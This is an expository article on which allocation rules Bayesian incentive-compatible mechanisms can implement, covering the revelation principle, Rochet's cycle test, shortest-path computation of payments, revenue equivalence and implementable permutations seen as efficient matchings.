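# Which allocation rules can be implemented by Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanisms

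## Types, allocation rules and payments: what is to be implemented

In economic theory, mechanism design is the study of how to set the rules of an auction, a vote or a trade when the participants know things about themselves that the rule-maker does not. For example, a seller does not know what a buyer would pay, and a town council does not know how much each resident would value a bridge. If the outcome depends on what people say about themselves, some may do better by lying. The economist Leonid Hurwicz made this problem central to the subject in 1972, when he introduced incentive compatibility.

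An allocation rule specifies who gets what as a function of people's private information, or types. The rule is implementable if the designer can find payments that make everyone willing to report their type truthfully. Some rules are not implementable, however much the designer is willing to spend. When each person has finitely many possible types, a rule is implementable if and only if a finite system of linear inequalities has a solution. In economic terms, a solution is a set of mutually consistent prices.

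### The model

Each of n agents has a *type*. Agent i's type θᵢ represents everything she privately knows and comes from a finite set. A profile θ lists one type for each agent, and θ₋ᵢ lists the types of everyone except i. Agent i's belief about the others assigns a probability P(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) to each combination of their types, given her own. If types are independent, this belief is the same whatever her own type, but if they are correlated, she learns something about the others from her own type. For example, a supplier whose costs have risen with the price of raw materials will expect her rivals' costs to be high too.

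An *allocation rule* g maps the agents' reported types to an outcome. A *payment rule* p maps the reported types to a payment by each agent, which is negative if she receives money. Agent i of type θᵢ values outcome x at vᵢ(x, θᵢ), measured in money, and her utility is this value minus her payment. In the *direct mechanism* (g, p), all agents report their types simultaneously, and the designer applies g and p to the reports.

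Kuang, Liu and Wu (2023), in *Generic Bayesian Implementability and Flows*, fit several standard problems into this framework. For a public good such as a bridge, the outcomes are "build" and "do not build", and a natural allocation rule is to build when the reported values add up to more than the cost. In bilateral trade, there is one seller and one buyer, and efficiency requires a sale whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does. A third problem is to allocate several identical objects among a larger number of people who each want one. The framework also allows a person's values to depend on other people's types. Müller, Perea and Wolf, in *Weak Monotonicity and Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility*, give the example of a painting, which is worth more to its owner if other people like it, because their taste affects its resale price.

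### Why truthful reports are enough

Few real institutions ask people for their types. In an auction, for example, people submit bids, and they shade them. By the *revelation principle*, it is still enough to study direct mechanisms with truthful reports, because for every equilibrium of every mechanism there is a direct mechanism with a truth-telling equilibrium that leads to the same outcomes and payments.

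The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, gives the proof in a paragraph. Suppose an agent of type t sends the message m(t) in the original equilibrium. The designer now asks for types instead, and when an agent reports t, the designer enters m(t) into the old mechanism on the agent's behalf. If type t could gain by reporting t′, it could already have gained in the old mechanism by sending m(t′), and m would not have been an equilibrium.

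The same paper gives a double auction as an example of the construction. Values here can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so types are not finite, but the logic is the same. A seller names an asking price and a buyer names a bid. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. When both values are uniformly distributed, there is an equilibrium in which, over the range where trade can happen, a seller with value w asks 2w/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if v exceeds w by at least 1/4. In the equivalent direct mechanism, the seller reports w and the buyer reports v, and they trade at a price of (v + w)/3 + 1/6 when the gap is at least 1/4. Neither has a reason to exaggerate, because the mechanism already adjusts their reports the way they would have adjusted their own ask and bid in the auction.

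The principle is most useful for proving negative results. If no payment rule makes truth-telling an equilibrium for some allocation rule, then no auction or bargaining procedure can produce that allocation rule in equilibrium.

### Two standards of incentive compatibility

A direct mechanism is *Bayesian incentive compatible* (BIC) if each type of each agent does best, on average over the others' types, by telling the truth when the others do. For every agent i, every true type θᵢ and every possible misreport θ′ᵢ,

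E[ vᵢ(g(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) − pᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) | θᵢ ] ≥ E[ vᵢ(g(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) − pᵢ(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) | θᵢ ],

where agent i takes the expectation with her belief P(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ). A direct mechanism is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* (DIC) if truth is best whatever the others report. When each agent's value depends only on her own type, this means that

vᵢ(g(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) − pᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(g(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) − pᵢ(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) for every θ₋ᵢ.

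In that case DIC implies BIC, since an inequality that holds for every θ₋ᵢ also holds on average, but BIC does not imply DIC. DIC also imposes many more inequalities, for example 900 per agent rather than 90 when there are two agents with ten types each.

In both conditions the allocation rule g is given, so every value in the inequalities is a known number. Only the payments are unknown, and they enter linearly. An allocation rule is *implementable* by a BIC mechanism if at least one payment rule satisfies all the inequalities. An allocation rule can therefore be implementable even if a particular payment rule violates some of them.

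An example from Roger Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), shows the difference. A good is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $20 or $100 to a buyer, with all four combinations equally likely. The allocation rule is to trade unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. If the price is halfway between the two reported values, an honest seller whose value is $0 sells for $10 or $50 and expects $30. If he claims a value of $80, he sells only to a buyer whose value is $100, but at $90, and expects $45, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

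The same allocation rule can still be implemented with different payments. If the designer adds $15 of her own money whenever the seller reports $0, an honest $0 seller expects $45, the same as he could get by lying, and a seller whose value is $80 still loses by claiming $0. A matching $15 rebate for a buyer who reports $100 removes her incentive to lie, so the mechanism is BIC. It is not DIC, because a $0 seller who learned that the buyer's value was $100 would get $65 by being honest and $90 by lying. The designer can remove this incentive by instead paying the seller $90 whenever the buyer reports $100, whatever he himself reports, and $10 when he sells to a $20 buyer. His report then never changes what he receives for a sale that would have happened anyway.

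How much the choice between DIC and BIC matters depends on the other restrictions. In *Bilateral Trade with Correlated Values*, Dobzinski and Shaulker (2023) require that the seller receive exactly what the buyer pays and that neither trader lose from trading. Under these restrictions and with correlated values, mechanisms that are DIC for both traders cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible welfare, but a BIC mechanism in which the buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer secures about 63 per cent of it.

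### The smallest failure

Some allocation rules cannot be implemented with any payment rule, even when there are only two types. For example, a single buyer values a good at either 1 (the low type) or 2 (the high type), and the allocation rule gives the good only to the low type. A public agency might want this rule if it took low willingness to pay as a sign of poverty.

Let p_L be the payment after the report "low" and p_H the payment after the report "high". The difference p_L − p_H is the extra price of buying. The low type must be willing to buy at that price:

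1 − p_L ≥ −p_H, so p_L − p_H ≤ 1.

The high type must be willing to go without:

−p_H ≥ 2 − p_L, so p_L − p_H ≥ 2.

If only the low type buys, the extra price must be at most 1 for the low type to report honestly and at least 2 to keep the high type from posing as low. Prices are inconsistent when, as here, each type's condition can easily be met alone but no price meets both. If only the high type buys, any extra price between 1 and 2 works.

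A randomised version of the reversed rule cannot be implemented either. Suppose the low type gets the good with probability a and the high type with probability b. The low type's inequality becomes p_L − p_H ≤ a − b and the high type's becomes p_L − p_H ≥ 2(a − b). Both can hold only if a ≤ b, so no payments can implement a rule that gives the low type even a slightly higher probability of getting the good.

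Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves a condition on values alone. Define the *misreport loss* l(θ, θ′) as the value type θ gets from her own allocation minus the value she would get from that of θ′. In the original example, the low type's misreport loss is 1 − 0 = 1 and the high type's is 0 − 2 = −2. The sum is −1, and when the sum is negative, no payment rule can implement the allocation rule. Müller and colleagues add the same inequalities for any two types of one agent when there are many agents, using expected values in place of values. They assume independent types, so both types average over the other agents' types with the same probabilities, and the expected payments cancel. If the two types held different beliefs, they could expect different payments from the same report. The general test for whether suitable payments exist extends the sum to longer cycles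 of types.

### One truthful equilibrium, or only good equilibria

BIC makes truth-telling an equilibrium, but not necessarily the only one. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an example with two agents, each of type 0 or 1 with equal probability, in which the outcome is the pair of reports. Each agent gets −1 if exactly one of them lies and 0 otherwise, so it is an equilibrium for both to tell the truth and also for both to lie.

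*Full* implementation is stricter because it requires every equilibrium of the mechanism to lead to a desired outcome. *Bayesian Implementation* (Jackson, 1991) showed that, in economic environments with three or more agents, some mechanism has equilibria that exactly match a desired set of allocation rules if and only if the set satisfies incentive compatibility, *Bayesian monotonicity* and a technical condition called closure, which a single rule satisfies automatically. *Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (Yan, 2024) explains how Bayesian monotonicity works. For any pattern of lies that would lead to an undesired result, there must be an alternative plan that no type of some agent would gain from if everyone else were honest, but that at least one of her types strictly prefers when the others are lying. The designer can then let her demand the alternative, because she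 has no reason to do so unless the lies are being told.

The two notions differ less when the designer can use payments. Whitmeyer proves that if types are finite and independent, each agent's values depend only on their own type, and truth-telling is strictly better than every misreport, then the designer can alter the payments so that truth-telling is the only equilibrium. This changes neither the allocation rule nor the expected payment for each report when the others are honest. Under these assumptions, an agent's expected payoff depends on how often the others make each report, not on whether those reports are true, so the new payments need only discourage frequencies that differ from those under honest reporting. With two agents and two equally likely types each, one agent receives a bonus when the reports match and pays a fine when they differ, and the other does the reverse. The bonus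 and the fine cancel on average when the opponent is honest. If they are large enough, no equilibrium involves lying.

This result does not cover the example in which both agents lie, because there each agent's payoff depends on the other's true type. It also does not directly cover every implementable rule. If all types receive the same allocation and hold the same beliefs, no payments can make telling the truth strictly better than lying, because any discount for one report would attract every type. Kuang and colleagues, like Müller and colleagues, call a rule implementable if some payments make truth-telling an equilibrium, even if the mechanism also has other equilibria.

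### Why participation costs nothing at this stage

The BIC inequality does not guarantee that an agent wants to take part. An agent who is free to stay out will do so if her *interim* utility, which she expects once she knows her own type but not the others', is lower than her utility outside the mechanism. If the designer has outside money to spend, the need for voluntary participation excludes no further allocation rules. The designer can lower agent i's payment by the same constant after every report. Because the inequality compares two reports by the same type, both sides rise equally and it still holds. With finitely many types there is a largest shortfall in interim utility, and a constant of that size makes every type willing to take part.

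The buyer in the earlier example values a good at 1 or 2, and under the rule only the high type buys. If she is charged 1.5 for the good and an entry fee of 3 whatever she reports, truth-telling is optimal for both types, but the low type ends up with −3 and the high type with −2.5, so neither would enter. Without the fee, they get 0 and 0.5, and their incentives to report truthfully are the same. Kuang and colleagues leave participation out of their definition of implementability for this reason. This argument assumes that someone will fund any constant added to the payments, which is not a harmless assumption when the agents' payments must balance among themselves.

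## The cycle test for the existence of prices

If the misreport losses of every pair of types add up to at least zero, suitable prices exist for each pair separately, but with more than two types they may not exist for all the types together. The economist Jean-Charles Rochet published the general test in 1987. It is simplest for a single agent, who has no other agents' types to average over, so BIC and DIC are the same condition.

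### The type graph

Suppose the agent has N possible types. With the payments collected on one side, the condition for type θ not to claim θ′ is

p(θ) − p(θ′) ≤ v(g(θ), θ) − v(g(θ′), θ) = l(θ, θ′).

The misreport loss l(θ, θ′) is therefore the most that type θ can pay beyond what type θ′ pays without wanting to report θ′. If it is negative, type θ prefers the allocation of θ′ to her own, so she must pay less than θ′.

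There are N(N − 1) of these inequalities, and each limits the difference between two payments. Müller and colleagues represent them as a network, the *type graph*. Each type is a node, and an arc runs from each type θ to every other type θ′ with length l(θ, θ′), which may be negative.

A path through the graph corresponds to a chain of inequalities. If type 1 can pay at most 4 more than type 2, and type 2 at most 2 more than type 3, then type 1 can pay at most 6 more than type 3, even if the direct inequality between types 1 and 3 would allow 8. In general, p(θ) − p(θ′) is at most the length of every path from θ to θ′, and the shortest path gives the tightest limit.

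### Rochet's theorem

A cycle is a path that returns to the type where it began. An allocation rule satisfies *cyclical monotonicity* if the misreport losses around every cycle sum to at least zero, that is, if the type graph has no cycle of negative length. Rochet proved in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987) that an allocation rule is implementable if and only if it satisfies this condition.

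The condition is necessary because payments cancel around a cycle. Suppose the payment rule p satisfies all the inequalities, and take any cycle θ₁, θ₂, …, θₖ, θ₁. The inequalities along it are

p(θ₁) − p(θ₂) ≤ l(θ₁, θ₂), p(θ₂) − p(θ₃) ≤ l(θ₂, θ₃), …, p(θₖ) − p(θ₁) ≤ l(θₖ, θ₁).

Each payment appears on the left once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left-hand sides add up to zero. The losses on the right must therefore add up to at least zero.

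For the converse, suppose that no cycle is negative. Fix a reference type θ₀ and let p(θ) be the length of the shortest path from θ to θ₀. A shortest path exists because removing a cycle from a path cannot make it longer when no cycle is negative, so we need only consider the finitely many paths that visit each type at most once. If there were a negative cycle, a path could be made ever shorter by repeating it.

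These payments satisfy every inequality. One way to get from θ to θ₀ is to go to θ′ first and take the shortest path from there, a total length of l(θ, θ′) + p(θ′). The shortest path from θ cannot be longer than this, so

p(θ) ≤ l(θ, θ′) + p(θ′),

which is the inequality that keeps θ from claiming θ′. Kuang and colleagues restate the proof with a variant that leaves one end of the path free, so that nobody has to choose a reference type.

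The theorem assumes little about preferences except that utility is value minus payment, and types need not have any natural order. Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, recalls that earlier theory covered only a single good and types that differ in one dimension, with higher types always willing to pay more for an extra unit. He also notes that the same inequalities can describe N different people who each receive a bundle of goods at a price. Cyclical monotonicity is then the condition for prices to exist at which nobody envies anyone else's purchase.

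Rochet's original paper draws an analogy with revealed preference theory, in which an economist observes what someone buys at known prices and asks whether any utility function could explain the choices. The revealed preference test also rules out certain cycles, but in implementation the values are known and the prices have to be found.

The theorem also holds with infinitely many types. Dworczak and Zhang, in *Implementability, Walrasian Equilibria, and Efficient Matchings*, show that if values are bounded from below, a rule is implementable for an infinite set of types whenever it is implementable for every finite subset.

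### A failure with three types

The following allocation rule passes the test for every pair of types but fails it for all three.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | A |
| Type 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Type 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | C |

Types 1 and 2 value their own allocations at 2 + 2 = 4 in total and each other's at 3 + 0 = 3, so their misreport losses sum to 1. If these were the only two types, the designer could get both to report truthfully by charging between 1 and 2 more for B than for A. The numbers are the same for types 2 and 3 and for types 3 and 1.

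With all three types, B must cost at least 1 more than A, or type 1 would claim to be type 2. Likewise, C must cost at least 1 more than B, and A at least 1 more than C. A would then have to cost at least 3 more than itself, which is impossible. In the type graph, the cycle from type 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 has length −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. The direction matters, because the reverse cycle has length 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

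In some markets the payment can depend on how much the agent turns out to gain, as when an oil company pays a royalty on its revenue in addition to a fixed sum. *Implementability with contingent contracts* (Yoon, 2020) studies which rules such contracts can implement when a larger gain always leaves the agent better off. Its test is weaker than cyclical monotonicity, but the three-type rule fails it too. If type 1 claims to be type 2, she gains 3 under a contract that gives an honest type 2 only 2, so she ends up better off than an honest type 2. Type 1 will therefore tell the truth only if doing so leaves her strictly better off than an honest type 2. By the same argument, an honest type 2 must do strictly better than an honest type 3, and an honest type 3 strictly better than an honest type 1, so the three requirements cannot all hold.

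Royalties can implement some other rules that fixed prices cannot. Suppose one type values A at 1 and B at 0, another values A at 3 and B at 1, and the rule gives A to the first type and B to the second. The losses from swapping are 1 and −2, which sum to −1, so no fixed prices work. With an 80 per cent royalty on A and no other payments, each type prefers the item the rule gives it. The first type keeps 0.2 from A and would get nothing from B, and the second gets 1 from B and would keep only 0.6 from A.

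### Computing the answer

Checking cycles one at a time soon becomes impractical. Ten types have 90 inequalities but 1,112,073 cycles. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, gets the answer without listing the cycles. It starts with every payment at zero and goes through the inequalities in turn. Wherever p(θ) is larger than p(θ′) + l(θ, θ′), it lowers p(θ) to that amount. It repeats this process until nothing changes.

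After k passes, each payment is at most the length of every path of k or fewer arcs that starts at its type. If no cycle is negative, visiting a type twice never shortens a path, so paths of more than N − 1 arcs are irrelevant and the payments stop changing after at most N − 1 passes. If a payment still changes in pass N, some cycle is negative and the rule is not implementable. In the three-type example, the payments go from (0, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, −2), then to (−2, −3, −3), then to (−4, −4, −5), and would keep falling forever. The change in the third pass shows that the rule is not implementable.

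Either answer is easy to verify. If the algorithm returns payments, anyone can check them against the inequalities. If it does not, tracing back the reductions leads to a negative cycle, and adding up the losses around it proves that no payments exist.

Each pass covers N(N − 1) inequalities, so N passes take a number of steps proportional to N³, or about a million for a hundred types. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm takes a similar number of steps and finds the shortest path between every pair of types. It starts from the direct arcs, then allows detours through type 1, then also through type 2, and so on, keeping each detour that shortens a path. If there is a negative cycle, the algorithm finds a path of negative length from some type back to itself.

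For decades, Bellman–Ford was the fastest known method when arc lengths can be any real numbers, positive or negative. Jeremy Fineman found a faster one in 2024, and further improvements soon followed. *An n²⁺ᵒ⁽¹⁾ Time Algorithm for Single-Source Negative Weight Shortest Paths* (Khanna and Song, 2026) gives a randomised algorithm whose running time on N types grows only slightly faster than N². Little improvement on this is possible for a complete type graph, since reading the table of misreport losses already takes about N² steps. *Bellman-Ford in Almost-Linear Time* (Hair, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose running time is almost proportional to the number of arcs in any graph. This is a further gain for a designer only if many of the inequalities are redundant and she knows which ones to leave out.

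### Payments as prices on a menu

If two types receive the same allocation, neither loses anything by claiming to be the other, so both arcs between them have length zero. The two inequalities then imply that their payments are equal. Otherwise, the type with the higher payment would claim to be the other and get the same allocation for less.

The payment therefore depends on the agent's report only through the allocation. The designer can post a menu of allocations with a price for each and let the agent choose, without asking for types. Economists call this the *taxation principle*, since a tax schedule also sets a payment for each choice, whatever the person's type. The items on the menu can be bundles, contracts or lotteries, so the principle also covers rules that allocate at random. Dworczak and Zhang treat the types as consumers who each buy one item, and use the principle to connect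 implementable rules with market prices and efficient matchings.

The principle can also make the problem much smaller. If a thousand types share ten allocations, the designer needs only ten prices. *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence* (Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues, 2009) mainly uses a graph whose nodes are allocations. In the notation used here, the length of the arc from allocation a to allocation b is the smallest loss that any type assigned to a would suffer by switching to b, because the price difference must be small enough to satisfy the type most tempted to switch.

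Suppose a buyer values each unit of a good at 1, 2 or 4, and a rule gives these types 0, 1 and 2 units. This rule can be implemented. The price of the first unit must be at least 1, or the low type would buy it, and at most 2, or the middle type would not. The price of the second unit must be at least 2, or the middle type would buy it, and at most 4, or the high type would not. Any prices in these ranges work, so the high type pays between 3 and 6 more than the low type.

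Comparing the high and low types directly gives a wider range of prices for two units. The low type will not want two units if they cost at least 2 in total, and the high type will prefer two units to none if they cost at most 8. The limits of 3 and 6 come from the paths through the middle type, which are shorter than the direct arcs.

Suppose the first unit costs 2 and the second costs 4. A buyer who values each unit at v then gets 0 from buying nothing, v − 2 from one unit and 2v − 6 from two, and her utility is the largest of these. The graph of her utility against v is a convex curve made of straight pieces, and the slope of each piece is the number of units she buys. The mathematician Tyrrell Rockafellar had already proved that a set of slopes belongs to some convex function if and only if it is cyclically monotone. His result covers implementation when values are linear in the type,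 as in this example. Rochet met him in Paris while working on the 1987 paper and, with his encouragement, extended the result to arbitrary values.

### How far the allocation rule determines the payments

Adding the same constant to every payment never changes incentives, so payments are at best unique up to a constant. To see how much further freedom there is, fix the payment of one type, the *anchor* θ₀, at zero. Kos and Messner (2013), in *Extremal incentive compatible transfers*, characterise the highest and lowest payments that the other types can then make. Both are shortest-path lengths. If d(θ, θ′) is the length of the shortest path from θ to θ′, the chains of inequalities in the two directions give

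−d(θ₀, θ) ≤ p(θ) ≤ d(θ, θ₀).

When the low type is the anchor in the example, the middle type pays between 1 and 2 and the high type pays between 3 and 6.

Kos and Messner prove that if the rule is implementable, charging every type her highest payment is incentive compatible, and so is charging every type her lowest. The highest payments are the ones from the proof of Rochet's theorem, with the anchor as the reference type. In the example, the highest payments are $0, $2 and $6, and the lowest are $0, $1 and $3. If the three types are equally likely, the seller's expected revenue per buyer is $2.67 with the highest payments and $1.33 with the lowest, although every type receives the same goods and the low type pays nothing in both cases.

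At the highest payments, the high type is indifferent between buying two units and one, and the middle type between one unit and none. Kos and Messner note that this pattern holds generally when there are finitely many types with linear values in one dimension. Every type other than the anchor is indifferent between reporting truthfully and posing as the next type toward the anchor.

Payments can lie within these limits and still fail. If the three types pay 0, 1 and 6, every payment is within its range, but the second unit costs 5, so the high type will buy only one. Dworczak and Zhang show that the average of two valid payment rules is also valid, and so is the rule that charges each type the higher of her two payments, or the lower. For example, the buyers can pay 0, 1 and 5 or 0, 2 and 4, so they can also pay 0, 2 and 5. This is why one payment rule can be the highest for all types at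 once.

An allocation rule satisfies *revenue equivalence* if the payments that implement it are unique up to a constant. The name comes from auction theory, where the revenue equivalence theorem states that, under certain assumptions, various auction formats earn the seller the same expected revenue. Heydenreich and colleagues prove that an implementable rule has this property if and only if

d(θ, θ′) + d(θ′, θ) = 0 for every pair of types.

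If the sum is zero, the upper and lower limits on the difference between the two payments are equal. If it is positive and θ′ is the anchor, the highest and lowest possible payments for θ differ.

Revenue equivalence usually fails when there are finitely many types and more than one allocation. If two types with unit values v and v′ receive q and q′ units, their losses from misreporting as each other sum to (v − v′)(q − q′), which is zero only if they have the same value or receive the same quantity. In the example, the sum is 1 for the low and middle types and 2 for the middle and high types. These add up to 3, the difference between the high type's highest and lowest payments.

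Much of the literature on optimal mechanisms assumes revenue equivalence because it simplifies the designer's problem. The allocation rule then determines the payments up to a constant. Kos and Messner point out that the designer can often simplify the problem in the same way without this assumption. To maximize revenue, she can assign each allocation rule its highest payments, adjusted so that everyone is willing to take part, and then choose the rule that raises the most revenue.

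### Why a continuum of types often removes the slack

The range of possible payments shrinks as types get closer together. Suppose the buyer's value can rise from 1 to 4 in n equal steps, and the quantity she receives rises evenly from 0 to 2. Each step adds (3/n) × (2/n) to the range of the top type's payment, so all n steps add 6/n. With two steps, the top type pays between 3.5 and 6.5 more than the bottom type. With 30 steps, she pays between 4.9 and 5.1 more, and with a continuum of values, she pays exactly 5 more.

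In the continuous case, a formula that Myerson derived in 1981 gives the payments directly from the quantities. If the lowest possible value is v₀ and a buyer with this value receives nothing, then

p(v) = p(v₀) + v·q(v) − ∫ q(s) ds,

where the integral runs from v₀ to v. For the top type in the example, v·q(v) is 4 × 2 = 8 and the integral is 3, which again gives 5.

The slack also disappears for a good that comes in whole units if the possible values fill an interval. If the only possible values are 1, 2 and 4, the price of the first unit can be anything from 1 to 2 because nobody's value lies in between. If all values from 1 to 2 are possible and the rule gives the first unit to everyone who values it at 1.60 or more, the price must be exactly 1.60. At a price of 1.65, a buyer with a value of 1.62 would not buy, and at 1.55, a buyer with a value of 1.58 would.

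Heydenreich and colleagues prove a general result of this kind that also covers multidimensional types. If there are finitely many outcomes, the set of types is connected (all in one piece), and the value of each outcome changes continuously with the type, then every implementable rule satisfies revenue equivalence. In a connected set, some types that receive different allocations must be arbitrarily close together. Two such types put almost the same value on each allocation, so the price difference between their allocations can vary only slightly before one of them gains by misreporting. This argument fails if the set of types has a gap. For a buyer with a single value per unit, Kos and Messner use their formulas to show that the highest and lowest payments can differ only because of gaps in the set of possible values.

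A continuum of types does not always make payments unique up to a constant. In another example from Heydenreich and colleagues, a supplier divides one unit of a good among several retailers. A retailer's type t is the amount she needs, which is above 0 and at most 1. Each unit of shortfall costs her one unit of money, and any excess is useless to her. Suppose the supplier always gives one favoured retailer exactly the amount she reports. If he charges her nothing, overstating her need makes no difference to her, and understating it costs her the amount of the shortfall. If he instead pays her 1 − t for a report of t, the extra money she would get by understating her need exactly offsets the cost of the shortfall. She has no reason to lie under either payment rule, and the two rules do not differ by a constant.

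Making the steps between types smaller does not eliminate the total slack, because the losses of two neighbouring types sum to the difference between their needs. If the retailer's possible needs are 1/n apart, the n − 1 steps from the lowest to the highest leave a total slack of 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1 as n grows. In the buyers example, the sum for two neighbouring types was the product of a small difference in value and a small difference in quantity, so it shrank much faster. The general result does not apply here because there are infinitely many possible allocations.

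Payments are unique up to a constant if the supplier divides the good in proportion to the reported needs, but not if he also caps each retailer's share at the amount she reports. With the cap, every retailer receives exactly what she asks for whenever the reported needs add up to less than the supply, just as the favoured retailer does.

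## Implementable rules as efficient matchings of types with allocations

The three-type rule failed because no prices for A, B and C would make every type willing to take the item the rule gave it. Economists look for the same kind of prices in a market, where all buyers must be content with their own purchases. Dworczak and Zhang use this parallel to derive a second exact test for a single agent with finitely many types. When a rule fails the test, the same calculation yields a related implementable rule.

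### A market in which the types are the buyers

We can treat each type as a consumer who wants only one good, and each allocation that the rule assigns as a good. If two types receive the same allocation, it counts as two identical goods, so there are as many goods as consumers. A *competitive equilibrium* of this economy consists of a price and an owner for each good, such that no consumer would rather have another good at its price.

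Finding payments that implement the rule is then the same problem as finding equilibrium prices. By the taxation principle, the payment depends only on the allocation, so the same inequality keeps type θ from reporting θ′ and consumer θ from buying the good assigned to θ′. In Dworczak and Zhang's model, consumers may also buy nothing, but lowering every price by the same amount makes all of them willing to buy.

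A *matching* gives every type one good and uses every good once. It is *efficient* if no other matching has a higher total value. Dworczak and Zhang prove that a rule is implementable exactly when it is an equilibrium allocation of this economy, and exactly when its matching of types with goods is efficient. The three-type example has six matchings:

| Type 1 gets | Type 2 gets | Type 3 gets | Total value |
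|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| B | C | A | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| C | A | B | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| A | C | B | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 |
| B | A | C | 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 |
| C | B | A | 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 |

The first row shows the original rule. Its total value is 6, so it is not efficient and no prices can implement it. Prices can implement only the matching with a total value of 9. That matching gives all three types their favourite item, so it can be implemented even with every price set to zero.

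The table also shows how this test relates to cyclical monotonicity. To get from the rule to any other matching, one passes goods around one or more separate cycles of types, and the total falls by the sum of the misreport losses around those cycles. The cycle of length −3 raises the total from 6 to 9, and the reverse cycle, of length 6, lowers it from 6 to 0. The three swaps each have length 1 and lower the total to 5. If a rule passes the test for every pair of types, no single swap improves it, but passing goods around a cycle of three or more types still might.

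### Where the prices come from

One half of the proof works like the cycle test. If prices support the rule g, then at those prices no type prefers the good that another matching would give it. When we add these inequalities over all types, the prices cancel because both matchings use every good once. So g has at least as high a total value as the other matching.

The other half uses linear programming. Let x(θ, ω) be the share of good ω that goes to type θ. An efficient matching solves the *assignment problem*:

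maximise Σ x(θ, ω) v(ω, θ), where the shares are non-negative, each type's shares sum to 1 and each good's shares sum to 1.

This problem allows fractions of goods, but they do not increase the maximum total value. Fahli and Galichon (2026), in *Optimal Transport in Economics*, cite the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, by which every such table of shares is an average of whole matchings, so it cannot be worth more than the best of those matchings.

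Every linear program has a dual program, with one variable for each constraint. Here u(θ) belongs to the constraint that type θ receives one good in total, and p(ω) to the constraint that there is one unit of good ω. The dual program is

minimise Σ u(θ) + Σ p(ω), where u(θ) + p(ω) ≥ v(ω, θ) for every type and every good.

The variable p(ω) is the price of good ω, and u(θ) is the utility of type θ after she has paid. By the duality theorem, the two programs have the same optimal value. If g is efficient, its total value therefore equals the sum of all the u's and p's in an optimal dual solution. This means that the terms u(θ) + p(g(θ)) − v(g(θ), θ) add up to zero over all types. None of them is negative, so each is zero, and u(θ) = v(g(θ), θ) − p(g(θ)). Substituting this into the dual constraint gives

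v(g(θ), θ) − p(g(θ)) ≥ v(ω, θ) − p(ω) for every good ω,

which is the inequality that makes type θ report truthfully.

In the example, utilities of 3 and prices of 0 satisfy all the dual constraints and add up to 9. Prices that supported the original rule would give a dual solution worth only 6, which is impossible because there is a matching worth 9. The difference of 3 is the amount by which the price of A would have to exceed itself to support the original rule.

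### Efficient for whom?

The consumers in this economy are the possible types of one agent, only one of which is the agent's actual type. The matching of types with goods can therefore be efficient even if the goods don't go to the people who value them most. Suppose an auctioneer always gives a painting to the same bidder, whatever anyone reports. All of this bidder's types receive the same allocation, so every matching has the same total value and the rule is implementable, even if another bidder would have paid ten times as much.

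The probabilities of the types do not matter for the test either. Each type counts once, because even a very rare type must be willing to tell the truth.

### Some permutation always works

There are finitely many matchings, so at least one has the highest total value. Dworczak and Zhang conclude that every allocation rule has an implementable permutation, in which the designer hands out the same allocations but possibly to different types. For generic values, meaning all values except those that produce an exact tie, only one permutation is implementable. With ten types, that is one out of 3,628,800. If there is a tie, each of the tied matchings is implementable, and any prices that support one also support the others.

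Once the designer has chosen the allocations, one for each type, she therefore has almost no control over which type gets which allocation. In the earlier example, a public agency wanted to give a good only to a buyer with a low value, but the implementable permutation gives it only to a buyer with a high value. Permuting a rule helps only a designer who doesn't mind the agent's expected value rising.

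### The link with optimal transport

*Optimal transport* is the general problem of matching two populations at the highest total value or the lowest total cost. It goes back to 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked how to move soil from excavations to places that needed filling over the shortest total distance. Unlike in the assignment problem, the members of a population can have different weights, and the populations can be infinite. Fahli and Galichon treat Rochet's theorem as an instance of optimal transport's duality theory. They found 676 economics papers since 1990 that use the phrase "optimal transport", more than half of them published between 2021 and 2025.

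Much current work in mechanism design goes beyond testing a given rule. To maximize revenue, a seller must choose the allocations as well as the prices, so she does not start with a fixed set of goods. Duality helps prove that a menu is optimal, because any feasible solution of the dual problem sets an upper limit on revenue, and no menu can earn more than one that reaches that limit. Fahli and Galichon report that Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos used this method in 2017 to solve the case of one buyer and several goods. When several bidders compete for the same supply, matching types with allocations is no longer enough, and researchers use a related formulation based on flows.

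### Repairing a rule by rematching reports

The permutation result has a practical use in large auctions. Finding the best allocation of mobile-phone spectrum or airport landing slots can take a computer too long, so a designer may have to use an algorithm that finds only a good one. Such an algorithm may not be implementable. *Bayesian incentive compatibility via matchings* (Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian, 2015) and *Bayesian Incentive Compatibility via Fractional Assignments* (Bei and Huang, 2010) independently show how to make it implementable without examining how it works.

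Suppose one of the agents has the three types of the example, all equally likely, and the algorithm gives them A, B and C respectively. The designer keeps the algorithm but changes its input. When the agent reports type 1, 2 or 3, the designer enters type 2, 3 or 1 respectively. The type entered is called the *surrogate*. The agent's three types now get B, C and A, as in the matching worth 9, and the agent's expected value rises from 2 to 3.

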